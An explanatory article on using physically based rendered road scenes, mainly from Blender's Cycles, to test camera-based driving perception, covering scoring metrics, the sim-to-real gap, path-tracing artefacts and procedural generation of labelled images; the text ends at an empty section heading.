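# Rendered road scenes as test images for camera-based driving perception, and how closely they match real camera images

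## Why rendered road images are used to test driving perception

A car that drives itself, or that brakes for a pedestrian its driver has overlooked, needs software that turns camera images into a description of the road, including where the vehicles, pedestrians and lanes are and which signs apply. Engineers call this software the perception system. They test it partly on recordings from real drives and partly on images computed from a 3D model of a road scene. Physically based rendering produces such images by using the laws of optics to calculate how light leaves the sun, a street lamp or a headlamp, how surfaces reflect it, and how much of it enters the camera. The results can look very much like photographs, but the test's usefulness depends on whether the perception system reacts to them as it would to the real road.

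In most driving systems, perception produces a description of the scene, and later stages use it to plan a path and operate the steering and brakes. If a pedestrian is missing from that description, the planner will not slow the car for them.

### What goes in, what comes out, and how testers score it

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, for red, green and blue. A frame from KITTI, a widely used set of recordings made in the German city of Karlsruhe, is about 1,242 pixels wide and 375 high, so the perception system has to find the cars in some 1.4 million numbers. Hagn (2024), in *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving*, works with two common forms of output. In object detection, the system draws a rectangle around each object and gives it a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence. In semantic segmentation, it assigns a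 class to every pixel. Other systems estimate distances or trace lane lines.

Testers compare the program's output with the ground truth, the correct answer for that image. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. A program that names 92 of 100 traffic signs correctly has an accuracy of 92 percent. Accuracy is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. If pedestrians cover one percent of an image, a program that labels every pixel "not pedestrian" is still 99 percent accurate.

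Intersection over union (IoU) avoids this. It divides the area that the predicted and the true region share by the area that they cover together. Take a true box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a predicted box of the same size that sits 10 pixels too far to the right. They share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, which gives an IoU of 0.6. For segmentation the same idea reads

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

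where TP counts the pixels that the system correctly gives to a class, FP those it wrongly gives to the class, and FN those of the class that it misses. The program that never labels a pedestrian scores zero for pedestrians. Averaging over all classes gives the mean IoU.

Testers usually score detectors by mean average precision (mAP). A detection counts as correct if its IoU with a true object of the same class reaches a threshold, often 0.5. The tester goes through the detections from most to least confident and tracks precision, the share of detections so far that are correct. Suppose the images contain two pedestrians and the detector returns three boxes, of which the first and third are correct. Precision is 1 when the first pedestrian is found and 2/3 when the second is found, so the average precision is about 0.83. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all classes. Benchmarks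 differ in the details, and some also average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which rewards tightly fitting boxes.

For pedestrians, testers often prefer the miss rate, FN / (TP + FN), which is the share of real pedestrians that the system fails to find. A detector can lower its miss rate by reporting pedestrians everywhere, but these false detections would make a car brake needlessly. Pedestrian benchmarks therefore measure the miss rate at nine settings, from one false detection per hundred images to one per image, and combine the nine values into a log-average, as Hagn explains.

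### Why render the test images

All these scores need labels, and labels for real images cost money. *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (Song, He and colleagues, 2023) gives a price of 0.86 US dollars for each segment a worker outlines. A typical image has 15 to 30 segments, so labeling it costs about 13 to 26 dollars. Some labels are almost impossible to get for real images at any price. *RealDriveSim* (Jadon, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of optical flow, which is the movement of every pixel from one frame to the next, and the tracking of hidden objects. A renderer already has the position and class of everything in its scene and can output them with the image.

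Human labels are also imprecise. Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016) observed in *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis* that KITTI's hand-drawn boxes are usually a little larger than the cars, with margins that vary between annotators. If a distant car fills 40 by 30 pixels and the annotator leaves a two-pixel margin on every side, the label measures 44 by 34. A detector that outlines the car perfectly then scores an IoU of 0.80, which counts as a failure at a threshold of 0.85. Sorting such cases from real defects is tedious and, in Hagn's view, hard to automate. Rendered labels are free of this noise as long as the labelling code has no bugs. However, if four pixels of a pedestrian show behind a van, the renderer will label them, and the tester still has to decide whether a system ought to have found the person.

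Rendered scenes can also show situations that are too dangerous to stage, such as a child running out between parked cars. Waiting for these situations on public roads takes very long. According to Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), who mapped 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that an automated car kills no more people than human drivers do. A software update can mean that some of that evidence has to be gathered again. In a 3D scene, testers can safely have the child run out a thousand times, at dusk, in rain or in a dark coat.

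Rendering also lets a tester change one condition while keeping the rest of the scene the same. Real recordings made in fog also differ from clear ones in traffic, light and usually the day, so a lower score could have several causes. FRIDA, a 2010 set of 90 rendered images, shows 18 urban road scenes, each once in clear air and four times in fog. If a system detects a car in the clear version but misses it in the foggy one, the fog caused the miss, at least within the simulation. This is probably the best reason to render test images, because such comparisons are almost impossible with real recordings.

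According to Song and colleagues, FRIDA was the first public synthetic dataset for driving. Larger ones came in 2016, when Gaidon and colleagues recreated five KITTI drives in a game engine to make Virtual KITTI, and another group took 25,000 labelled images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Game engines of that time relied on rasterisation, a fast method that projects surfaces onto the image and approximates much of the indirect light. In 2018 Wrenninge and Unger released *Synscapes*, a set of 25,000 street scenes made by path tracing, a slower method that estimates the light reaching each pixel by averaging many randomly chosen light paths. More recent datasets use Cycles, the physically based renderer in the free 3D program Blender. They include VALERIE and part of SynPeDS, both of which Hagn helped to build.

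### Training and testing ask for different things

Most synthetic driving datasets are used mainly for training, in which a program adjusts the perception system's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Training images need not be realistic. In domain randomisation, developers deliberately make them unrealistic, scattering objects at random and varying lights and textures so that the system learns to ignore such variation. The resulting scenes look very different from real ones, as Kar, Prakash and colleagues (2019) note in *Meta-Sim*. This hardly matters, because developers check the trained system on real images afterwards, and the rendered images are useful if they improve its results there.

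A test lacks that second check. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) fix the perception system's parameters, preprocessing and settings before they show it any images. The score is then the evidence, and there is no real recording of the child between the parked cars to compare it with. One strange-looking car may determine the whole test result, whereas it would do little harm among 25,000 training images.

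If the system misses a rendered pedestrian, it may have a real defect, or something in the rendering may have caused the miss and the system would have detected the same person on a real street. Wrenninge and Unger warn that a poor sensor simulation can make it impossible to tell which. Retraining the system on rendered images until the misses disappear would not help, because the retrained system is no longer the one in the car.

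A model can also give the correct output on a rendered image for the wrong reasons. Safaei and colleagues describe a steering model that produces the same angle for a real scene and its rendered copy, but relies on lane edges in the first and on artefacts in the sky in the second. The test therefore exercises something the model does not do on the road. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025), an earlier paper on the same problem, cautions that even physically based rendering does not guarantee that a system processes synthetic and real images in equivalent ways.

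In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving systems. The regulation requires manufacturers to ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap, also called the "reality gap" or "domain gap", is the difference between what a tester observes with simulated input and what the tester would observe with the corresponding real input. The observation can be a pixel value, a single detection or a score over thousands of images, and a gap in one does not necessarily mean a gap in the others.

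Kar and colleagues argued in 2019 that most researchers had worked on only one part of the gap between rendered and real images. This part, the appearance gap, comes from differences in how the same objects look, such as flat textures, wrong shadows and missing sensor noise. The other part, the content gap, comes from differences in which objects occur and how they are arranged. Their example is Virtual KITTI, which engineers and artists matched to streets in Karlsruhe. Tokyo has heavier traffic and far more high-rise buildings, so even flawless rendering would not make these scenes match Tokyo's streets. A survey, *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026), illustrates both gaps with a model trained only on clear daytime simulations. The model may fail at dusk because of the appearance gap, and it may miss a child running across the street because of the content gap, since its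 training scenes included no running children.

The split has a simple mathematical form. Write x for an image and y for its ground truth, the objects with their classes and positions. The probability of meeting a given image together with a given ground truth is

P(x, y) = P(x | y) · P(y).

The appearance gap is the difference between simulation and reality in how the same objects in the same places look in an image. The content gap is the difference in how often those objects occur in those places. *Bridging the Sim2Real gap with CARE* (2023), a paper on adapting detectors to real images, divides the appearance gap into differences across all pixels, such as lighting, and differences in individual objects, such as the look of a car model. It divides the content gap into differences in scene layout and differences in how often each class occurs.

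Testers want a content gap, since they render accidents and dark crossings because these are rare on real roads. As a result, a system's average score on such images is a poor estimate of its performance on the road. For example, a system that finds 99 percent of pedestrians by day and 80 percent by night will find 89.5 percent on a test set where half the pedestrians appear at night, but 97.1 percent on roads where one in ten does. These two figures would differ even if the rendering were perfect, but a tester who knows the proportions can convert one into the other. No such conversion exists for the appearance gap. To isolate it, researchers pair a real image with a rendered one of the same scene from the same viewpoint, keeping the content as similar as they can.

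A gap between rendered and real images can spoil a test in two ways, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence and false alarms. False confidence arises when the simulation is easier than reality, so real failures do not show up in it. For instance, a renderer that makes dark clothing too bright in headlamp light could let a detector pass a night test that it would fail on the road. False alarms are simulated failures that do not occur in reality. If a detector misses rendered pedestrians because their skin looks like plastic, engineers may spend weeks on a defect that exists only in the simulator. False confidence is more dangerous because engineers have no sign of a failure to investigate.

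A simulation can match the overall failure rate on the road and still miss real failures and produce false ones. Suppose a tester runs 100 situations once on the road and once in simulation, and gets ten failures on the road and ten in simulation. The failure rates are identical, but if only four situations fail in both, the simulation has missed six real failures and produced six that did not occur on the road. The tester has to compare the results situation by situation to find these errors.

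### Radiance, illuminance and luminance

Much of the appearance gap comes down to light, and three quantities describe it. The one a renderer computes is radiance: the light power travelling in a given direction, per unit of area facing that direction and per unit of solid angle. (Solid angle measures how much of the surrounding sphere of directions something fills, as an ordinary angle measures part of a circle.) In symbols,

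L = d²Φ / (dω dA⊥),

with Φ for the power, ω for the solid angle and A⊥ for the area perpendicular to the direction of travel. Radiance stays constant along a ray through empty space, a property that Physically Based Rendering's *Radiometry*, a chapter of the standard textbook, gives as a reason why it suits ray tracing. In clear air the door of a white van therefore has the same radiance from 50 metres as from 10. The van shrinks in the image, but the pixels it still fills do not get darker.

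Illuminance is the visible light that falls on a surface from all directions, per unit area, and is measured in lux. A full moon gives at most about 0.3 lux, a living room lamp around 50, an office 300 to 500, an overcast midday sky 10,000 to 25,000 and direct sunlight up to about 100,000. Unlike radiance, illuminance from a small lamp falls with the square of the distance, so a pedestrian 50 metres from a headlamp receives a quarter of the light that reaches one at 25 metres. Illuminance also depends on tilt, so a surface turned 60 degrees away from the lamp receives half as much light as one that faces it.

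Luminance is radiance weighted by the sensitivity of the human eye, which peaks in the green. A typical scene has a luminance of about 25 candelas per square metre at sunset, 700 under an overcast sky and 5,000 in full sun, while a common computer monitor reaches about 250. Luminance describes the light that leaves a surface towards the viewer, whereas illuminance describes the light that arrives at the surface. Fresh snow and wet asphalt side by side receive the same illuminance but differ greatly in luminance. A matte surface that reflects a fraction ρ of the light has a luminance of ρE/π, where E is the illuminance. In sunlight of 100,000 lux, a mid-grey surface with ρ = 0.18 therefore has a luminance of about 5,700 candelas per square metre, close to the figure for a sunny scene.

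Camera sensors weight wavelengths differently from the eye, so two lamps of equal luminance but different colour can produce different pixel values. A renderer that computed only luminance would lose the information needed to predict those values. Renderers for camera tests therefore compute radiance for several colours or wavelengths, and the weighting is applied in the camera model, which simulates the lens, sensor and image processing.

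## How a path tracer computes the light in a scene

For each pixel, a renderer computes the radiance that reaches the camera from the direction that pixel covers. A little of this light comes straight from the sun or a lamp, but most has first hit asphalt, paint, cloth or a house front, and some has hit several surfaces. In 1986, James Kajiya and, independently, David Immel and two colleagues published an equation that covers all of these paths.

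### The rendering equation

Take a point x on a surface and the direction ωₒ that leads from it to the camera. The radiance that leaves the point in this direction is

Lₒ(x, ωₒ) = Lₑ(x, ωₒ) + ∫ f(x, ωᵢ, ωₒ) · Lᵢ(x, ωᵢ) · cos θᵢ dωᵢ.

Lₑ is the light that the surface emits, which is zero for asphalt and large for a brake lamp. The integral adds up the reflected light over all incoming directions in the hemisphere above the surface. Lᵢ is the radiance arriving from each direction ωᵢ, and f is the share that the surface reflects towards the camera. θᵢ is the angle between the incoming direction and the perpendicular to the surface, and its cosine accounts for slanting light spreading over a larger area.

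The incoming light, Lᵢ, makes the equation hard to solve. The light that reaches the asphalt from a white van is the light that leaves the van towards the asphalt, so the same equation applies to the van and to everything that lights it. The unknown quantity therefore appears on both sides of the equation, and for a street full of parked cars nobody can write the solution as a formula.

The basic equation also omits some effects. It treats each wavelength separately, so it leaves out fluorescence, in which a material such as the dye in a high-visibility vest absorbs light of one colour and emits it as another. It also leaves out polarisation, which affects reflections from wet roads, and assumes clear air between surfaces. Extended versions handle glass, fog and fluorescence, but a given renderer may include only some of these extensions.

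### The BRDF

The factor f is the bidirectional reflectance distribution function, or BRDF. It is the ratio of the radiance leaving in one direction to the light that a surface receives from another, per unit area:

f(x, ωᵢ, ωₒ) = dLₒ / (Lᵢ cos θᵢ dωᵢ).

A mirror's BRDF has one extremely sharp peak. The BRDF of an ideally matte surface is constant, because the surface looks equally bright from every side.

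A physically valid BRDF f meets two conditions, described in *5.6 Surface Reflection* of Physically Based Rendering. It is reciprocal, meaning that swapping the incoming and outgoing directions leaves its value unchanged. This lets a renderer trace light backwards, from the camera to the lamp, and still get the right answer. The BRDF also conserves energy, meaning that a surface never reflects more light than it receives. For every incoming direction, the integral of f · cos θₒ over all outgoing directions must be at most 1. The cosine alone integrates to π over the hemisphere, so a matte surface that reflects a fraction ρ of the light has f = ρ/π.

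Bui Tuong Phong's 1975 reflection model, used for the first synthetic images of shiny objects, was neither reciprocal nor energy conserving, according to the *Further Reading* section of Physically Based Rendering. Images made with such a model can look right when light reflects once but wrong when it reflects several times. If each surface returned 110 percent of the light it received, the light would be 77 percent stronger after six reflections than at the start.

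### Following one path

A path tracer estimates the integral by sampling random directions. For example, a pixel might show a patch of asphalt in the shadow of a house, with a white van in the sun across the street.

The program sends a ray from the camera through the pixel and finds the first surface in its way, the asphalt. From there it aims a shadow ray at the sun. The house blocks this ray, so direct sunlight adds nothing. The program then picks a random direction above the asphalt and follows a new ray, which meets the side of the van. A shadow ray from the van does reach the sun. If the van's side receives 60,000 lux and reflects 70 percent of it, its luminance is 0.7 × 60,000 / π, or about 13,400 candelas per square metre. Asphalt that reflects a tenth of the light passes on a tenth of this, so the path has brought 1,340 candelas per square metre to the pixel. (The renderer does the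 same sum in radiance, once for each colour.)

The path could continue from the van, but each surface absorbs some of the light, so only 0.1 × 0.7 = 7 percent of the light arriving along the next ray would reach the camera. Path tracers end such weak paths at random, a method known as Russian roulette. The program might stop the path with a probability of 75 percent and, if the path survives, multiply all the light it gathers from then on by four, which keeps the average result unchanged.

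The program then starts again at the camera. A second path may go from the asphalt to the sky and bring back 500, and a third may end at a dark hedge and bring back 30. The pixel's value is the average over all paths, which is about 620 after these three.

Shadow rays save a lot of work, because the sun covers so little of the sky that a uniformly random direction would hit it only about once in 90,000 tries. Cycles, the path tracer in Blender, also uses them, under the name "next event estimation". Shadow rays do not help with caustics, such as the bright patch on a road where a car window reflects the sun. A shadow ray from the asphalt goes straight to the sun and not by way of the window, so the program finds this light only if a random bounce hits the glass at the right angle. Blender's manual page *Reducing Noise* lists caustics among the effects that Cycles does not render well.

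### Noise and the number of samples

Averaging random paths is a Monte Carlo estimate. Write g(ω) for the whole expression under the integral and p(ω) for the probability density with which the program picks the direction ω. With N samples, the estimate is

G = (1/N) · Σ g(ωⱼ) / p(ωⱼ).

Dividing by p corrects for the program picking some directions more often than others. Many path tracers pick directions on a matte surface with p = cos θ/π. The cosine and π then cancel, and each sample reduces to ρ · Lᵢ, which is why the asphalt in the example passed on a tenth of the incoming light.

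*Ray Tracing Gems*, a collection of articles on rendering, points out that random sampling handles integrals over many dimensions. A path with six bounces needs two random numbers per bounce, or twelve in all. A regular grid with ten values for each of those numbers would need a trillion paths per pixel.

The price is noise. The variance of an average of N independent samples is the variance σ² of a single sample divided by N, so the typical error is

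σ / √N.

Halving the noise therefore takes four times as many samples, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. Suppose one path in a hundred hits a bright reflection and returns 100 units, while the others return 0. The correct pixel value is 1, and σ is about 10. The typical error is as large as the pixel value with 100 samples and still 10 percent of it with 10,000.

Better sampling can make σ smaller. Cycles, for example, can choose among the lamps in a scene by their distance and estimated strength, which should help on a street with fifty lamps. But such methods mostly shrink the constant in front of 1/√N and leave the square root unchanged, according to Wits University's *The law that sets the price of ray tracing*. Most renderers therefore stop early and denoise the image afterwards.

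### Where the result departs from the physics

With unlimited samples, bounces and wavelengths, a path tracer's only errors would come from its scene model or the equation it solves. In practice, users simplify the computation, and adding samples does not remove all of the resulting errors.

A path tracer's bounce limit sets how many times light can reflect between surfaces. Blender's *Light Paths* describes an infinite number of bounces as ideal and a smaller number as often sufficient. OTOY, which makes the Octane renderer, suggests about four bounces off matte surfaces for outdoor scenes and eight or more for interiors lit from outside. A simple calculation shows why these recommendations differ. In a closed space whose surfaces all reflect a fraction ρ of the light, direct light and the first n bounces make up 1 − ρⁿ⁺¹ of the total. With dark surfaces (ρ = 0.2), a limit of four bounces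 loses 0.03 percent of the light. In a white-painted underground car park (ρ = 0.8), the same limit loses 33 percent, so a setting that works on the street can make the car park much too dark. A limit of eight still loses 13 percent there.

Clamping, which caps how much light one sample can contribute, does more damage. It is used to prevent "fireflies", the single glaring pixels that appear when a rare path reaches a very bright light. In the example with the rare reflection of 100 units, a cap of 10 removes the fireflies but lowers the average from 1 to 0.1, no matter how many samples follow. Unity's *Field maximumIntensity*, a documentation page for another engine, also warns that a low cap darkens the overall result. This matters a lot at night, because lamps and their reflections are the brightest things in the picture and the camera model needs their full strength to produce glare.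 Blender recommends capping only light that has bounced, which leaves directly visible lamps unchanged.

Denoising estimates what a noisy image would look like with more samples. Cycles offers neural-network denoisers from Intel and Nvidia, which work better if they also receive the plain surface colours. Without those colours, they can blur out detail, especially at low sample counts, according to Blender's *Sampling*. A distant pedestrian may be a dozen pixels high, and a denoiser could smooth away the detail that distinguishes the person from a post.

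Blender 5.3, the current version, came out on 10 November 2026 and added another denoiser, Nvidia's DLSS 4.5 Ray Reconstruction (Whittaker, 2026, *Blender 5.3 Released With Vulkan Rendering Enabled by Default*). Creative Bloq's *Blender's Nvidia DLSS upscaling looks like a game changer for 3D art* reports that someone who saw an early demonstration in 2025 praised its speed but noticed ghosting behind moving objects and flickering glass. The released version may have less of both. For test images, the slower denoisers seem safer, and rendering with enough samples to need no denoiser is safer still.

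The remaining shortcut in Cycles is to represent the continuous spectrum of real light with three numbers, for red, green and blue. This can be inaccurate when a lamp or a surface varies strongly within one of the three bands. Suppose a lamp emits 2 units of light in one half of the red band and none in the other, and a jacket reflects 20 percent in the first half and 80 percent in the second. The jacket really reflects 0.4 units, but a three-channel renderer uses its average reflectance of 50 percent and gets 1 unit, which is 2.5 times the correct amount. The error is usually small in sunlight, whose spectrum is fairly smooth, but it can be large under sodium street lamps, which emit most of their light in a narrow yellow band.

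Version 5.3 also lets the standard Cycles material split white light into a rainbow, as a prism does, but 80 Level's *Principled BSDF In Blender's Cycles Now Supports Dispersion* describes the method as RGB-based rather than truly spectral. Testers who need full spectra must use another renderer. In *Validation of Physics-Based Image Systems Simulation With 3-D Scenes*, Lyu, Goossens and colleagues (2022) used a modified version of PBRT, the program that accompanies the textbook *Physically Based Rendering*, to predict a phone camera's image of a small box with coloured walls.

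### Traces that a neural network could pick up

Leftover noise and denoising are the most likely to disturb a perception system, because both change the fine pattern of neighbouring pixels that the first layers of an image network respond to. The strength of noise in a real camera depends mainly on how much light a pixel receives, whereas rendering noise depends on how hard it is for the path tracer to find the light. Rendering noise can therefore be strong under a parked car and almost absent on the open road beside it. In a video, unless the user sets the noise pattern to change, Cycles can also repeat it in every frame, so the noise stays in place while the scene moves.

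Even a very long calculation may not remove this noise. Lyu and colleagues used 3,072 rays per pixel, and their simulated and measured pixel values still scattered slightly more than sensor and photon noise would explain. They name rendering noise as one possible cause. Independent noise sources combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so rendering noise half as strong as the camera's raises the total by 12 percent, and rendering noise a quarter as strong raises it by 3 percent.

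Clamping dulls highlights on chrome and wet asphalt, and a network that has learned to find cars by their glints might use those highlights as a clue. The effects of bounce limits and three-channel colour are less conspicuous because they shift brightness or hue over whole areas. They can still hide a pedestrian by making the colour of a coat closer to that of the wall behind it.

A tester can easily check whether a particular detector reacts to these render settings by rendering the scene again with a different noise pattern, four times the samples and no denoiser. If the detector now finds a pedestrian it had missed, the render settings caused the miss. If it still misses the pedestrian, the tester can raise the bounce limit and switch off clamping before looking for a defect in the detector.

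### Cycles and the rasterising engines

A rasterising engine projects each triangle in the scene onto the image, keeps the nearest surface at every pixel and computes that surface's colour from a list of lamps. To find shadows, it usually draws the scene again from each lamp's position and records which surfaces its light reaches. This is very fast but yields only direct light. Rasterising engines differ mainly in how they add indirect light, which reaches a surface after bouncing off others.

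EEVEE, Blender's rasterising engine, works with the same scenes as Cycles, so a tester can render a scene in both and compare the images. For reflections and much of the indirect light, EEVEE follows rays through the depth buffer, a record of the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel. Blender's *Limitations* explains that these effects therefore leave out anything outside the view or hidden behind another object. On a wet road at night, the reflection of a car's tail lamps can vanish as the car leaves the picture. Rendering a margin around the image partly helps. Where the depth buffer lacks the surface a ray would hit, EEVEE can use light stored at chosen points in the scene.

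Other shortcuts in EEVEE matter for particular tests. Light can leak through thin walls. EEVEE scatters light in fog only once, whereas light in dense real fog scatters many times and forms a wide glow around headlamps. The rendered fog also does not appear in reflections or cast shadows on solid objects. EEVEE models only one refraction correctly, which is too few for a view through both side windows of a parked car.

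In its basic form, OGRE, an older open-source engine, computes direct light and shadows but replaces all indirect light with a constant "ambient" brightness. The underside of a car therefore receives as much indirect light as its roof, and the soft darkening where a tyre meets the road is missing unless the developer adds it separately.

Unreal Engine 5 comes closer to path tracing. Its Lumen system traces rays to compute indirect light in real time, but it often traces them against simplified versions of the objects and reuses results from earlier frames. As a result, small objects can be missing from the indirect light, and the glow on a wall can lag behind a headlamp that sweeps across it. Unreal also contains a true path tracer, so a reader cannot tell from the engine's name alone which method produced an image.

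Cycles avoids most of these errors because it tests its rays against the actual geometry, including whatever is hidden or out of view, but its images are noisier and take longer to render. Lyu and colleagues cite two studies in which networks trained on ray-traced images did better than networks trained on rasterised ones. Both results are about using the images for training, not for testing.

### What an image costs

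Path tracing can take hours per image. Lyu and colleagues rendered images of 3,024 by 4,032 pixels with 3,072 rays per pixel and up to six bounces, settings they chose to make the noise very small. Each image required 37 billion paths and took 15 hours on a computer with 40 processor cores. From experiments with a newer version of PBRT and an Nvidia RTX 3080 graphics card, they estimated that the same image would take about 1.5 hours.

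These figures are from 2022, and current cards are faster. For comparison, Whittaker reports that the interactive view in Blender 5.3, which uses rasterisation, drew one benchmark scene at about 282 frames per second on an Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada. The scenes, resolutions and cards differ, but the gap is so wide that these differences hardly matter. The switch to the Vulkan graphics interface that produced this speed does not make Cycles faster.

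Driving images are usually smaller. A KITTI frame has about a twenty-sixth as many pixels, so at the same quality it would take roughly 3.4 minutes on the 2022 card, if a street were as easy to render as a box. A test set of 25,000 such frames would take about 60 days. Using a quarter of the samples per pixel would cut that to 15 days but double the noise.

Cycles can shorten rendering time by stopping early in pixels that already have little noise, so that the sky takes fewer samples than a hedge, and by splitting the samples for one image between machines. Since version 5.2, it can also load only the parts of each texture that it needs, which saves memory in scenes with many textures, as Blender's *Cycles Texture Cache* explains. Blender will support version 5.2 until July 2028 (Blender, 2026), so it is a sensible choice for a test series that has to stay comparable over two years.

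## How labelled road images are generated in Blender and similar tools

A path tracer needs a complete 3D scene, and a large test set needs thousands of different scenes. Modelling them all by hand would take too long, so developers write programs that build scenes from random numbers, within limits the developers choose. These limits matter as much as the rendering, because a situation outside them never appears in the test.

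### From bare terrain to a finished image

*3D-LaneNet* (Garnett, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) describes such a program in enough detail to follow one image through it. The team, at General Motors, rendered road scenes in Blender for a network that finds the 3D course of traffic lanes in a single camera image.

The program begins with the ground, which it forms by adding up one to seven smooth hills and hollows, each up to 50 metres high or deep. It then chooses the number of lanes and decides whether a second road splits off or joins. Seen from above, the main road follows a fourth-degree polynomial,

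x(y) = a₀ + a₁y + a₂y² + a₃y³ + a₄y⁴,

where y is the distance along the road and x the sideways shift. Five points, 50 metres apart, determine the curve. The middle one never moves, and each of the others lies up to 10 metres to the left or right of its inner neighbour. The program lays this flat lane map over the hills, so that the road climbs and dips with the ground.

Only then does the road get its look. The program picks one of three road textures, sets the width and brightness of the lane markings, puts cars in the lanes and scatters trees over the terrain. Finally it places the camera in one of the lanes, sets the sun and renders the image. Within each range, every value is equally likely:

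| What the program chooses | Range |
|---|---|
| Lanes on the main road | 2 to 4 |
| Lane width | 3.2 to 4 m |
| Distance from one dash of a lane line to the next | 0.5 to 4.5 m |
| Cars | 1 to 24, from 6 models |
| Trees | 40 to 800 |
| Camera height | 1.4 to 1.9 m |
| Downward tilt of the camera | 0 to 5 degrees |
| Angle between the sun and the zenith | 0 to 45 degrees |

Garnett and colleagues made 306,000 images of 480 by 360 pixels in this way, 5,000 of them for testing.

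Random placement needs rules for the scenes to make sense. Hanel, Kreuzpaintner and Stilla (2018) reported in *Evaluation of a Traffic Sign Detector by Synthetic Image Data* that SYNTHIA, an early synthetic driving dataset, shows vehicles driving along a road that construction barriers block completely, and cars and pedestrians passing through each other. Recorded traffic can replace invented rules. In *R3ST*, Teglia, Melis Tonti and colleagues (2025) rebuilt two Chinese intersections in Blender and moved the vehicles along paths that a drone had filmed there.

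Scripts can generate the images unattended, since Blender's Python interface gives them access to virtually all of its functions (Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues, *VisionSIM*, 2026). An option listed in Blender's *Command Line Arguments* returns an error code when a script fails, so a cluster of computers can detect a broken scene and skip it. To make a scene repeatable, the developer stores the seed, the starting value from which the computer derives its random numbers. *Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI* (2026), which renders laboratory dishes in Blender, uses seeds this way. With the same seed and Blender version, a tester can rebuild a street months later and change only the colour of one coat.

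In *Spatial-Zero* (2026), a language model writes the Blender program for each scene, and automatic checks reject programs that put objects in the wrong places. The method would probably also work for road scenes, which the paper does not include.

### Depth, masks and boxes

Besides the picture, a renderer can output extra images, called passes, that store something other than colour. The depth pass stores the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel. The object index pass stores a number for the object at each pixel, and these numbers can be used to make a mask of each car or pedestrian.

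Boxes can come straight from the geometry. A point that lies X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead of it appears in the image at

u = u₀ + f · X/Z and v = v₀ + f · Y/Z,

where f is the focal length in pixels and (u₀, v₀) is the point straight ahead. The camera in Synscapes has a focal length of about 1,590 pixels, so a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall at a distance of 50 metres is 54 pixels high. Teglia and colleagues project the 3D box around each object in this way to get its 2D box.

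A projected box covers the whole object, including any part hidden behind something else. If a parked car hides the lowest 0.9 metres of the pedestrian, only 25 pixels of the pedestrian's height remain visible. A detector that outlines just the visible part gets an IoU of 0.47 with the projected box, which counts as a miss at the usual threshold of 0.5. The same output would exactly match a box drawn around the pedestrian's pixels in the mask. The tester has to use the same convention as the perception system's training labels.

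Labelling lanes also means deciding whether to include parts that the camera can't see. *Gen-LaneNet* (2020), a lane dataset rendered from three fixed virtual maps, keeps the parts hidden by cars, since a good detector should fill them in, but discards those hidden by the background.

The passes also have faults. According to Blender's *Passes*, the depth pass becomes noisy if the image has motion blur or a limited depth of field. The object index pass assigns each pixel to a single object, even where the edge of a coat covers only half of it. Another format, Cryptomatte, can store several objects per pixel and handles blur and transparency. *Infinite Photorealistic Worlds using Procedural Generation* (2023) presents a generator of natural landscapes that computes labels directly from the 3D geometry, because its developers found Blender's built-in passes wrong for translucent surfaces, fog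 and noisy or blurred images.

Blender has a threshold for how opaque a surface must be to count in the depth and index passes. On a street, this setting matters most for car windows. If it is zero, pixels that show a pedestrian through a transparent window get the car's label and the depth of the glass. At a higher setting, the same pixels can get the pedestrian's label and depth.

Blur, at least, is easy to keep out of the labels. Jungerman and colleagues do this by rendering a clean image first and adding the sensor's effects afterwards. They can then use the same rendering for many simulated cameras.

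### Synset Signset Germany

*Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset for a narrower task, naming the traffic sign in a cropped image. It has 500 images for each of 211 German sign classes, 105,500 in all, and includes signs introduced in 2020 that are still rare in real recordings. Each scene has a sign on a pole and usually a tree. A panoramic image, called an environment map, supplies both the surroundings and the light, so no street has to be modelled.

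Most of the effort went into the face of the sign. The program takes a clean drawing from Wikipedia's overview of German signs, fades its colours and adds grey patches where dirt, scratches or the remains of stickers should go. A generative adversarial network (GAN) then turns this template into a realistic worn surface. In a GAN, one network produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones, which pushes the first to improve. The training material came from more than 200 worn signs, which the city of Karlsruhe helped to collect.

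The network was trained only on small, randomly rotated patches with shuffled colour channels, so it can add wear to sign shapes and colours that were rare or absent among the 200, but it cannot learn that certain kinds of sign collect certain kinds of dirt. It also cannot handle signs with grey areas, because grey represents damage in the templates.

The program sets the rest of the scene at random. The sign's roughness, which determines how widely it spreads its mirror-like reflection, is between 0.2 and 0.4, and the pole's is between 0.4 and 0.6. Vertical poles are 8 to 12 centimetres thick. Half of them carry further signs above or below the main one, in combinations that Sielemann and colleagues compiled from the German traffic code and real examples. The camera always points at the centre of the sign. For vertical poles, its sideways angle follows a bell curve around zero with a standard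 deviation of 21 degrees. The program picks one of 327 environment maps and turns it to a random compass direction. In three quarters of the images, it also adds a randomly placed tree, which may cast a shadow on the sign, depending on the sun.

The simulation platform, Fraunhofer's OCTANE (not OTOY's Octane renderer), renders every scene in both Cycles and OGRE, so the dataset has two versions of each image that differ only in the rendering method. A classifier trained on real signs correctly identified 89.4 percent of the Cycles images and 87.4 percent of the OGRE images. OGRE also renders the masks, which keeps path-tracing noise out of them. After the lens and sensor effects are simulated, the values sampled for each image are saved to a file. The signs do not retroreflect, so the dataset provides little evidence about signs in headlamp light.

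### New streets and real photographs

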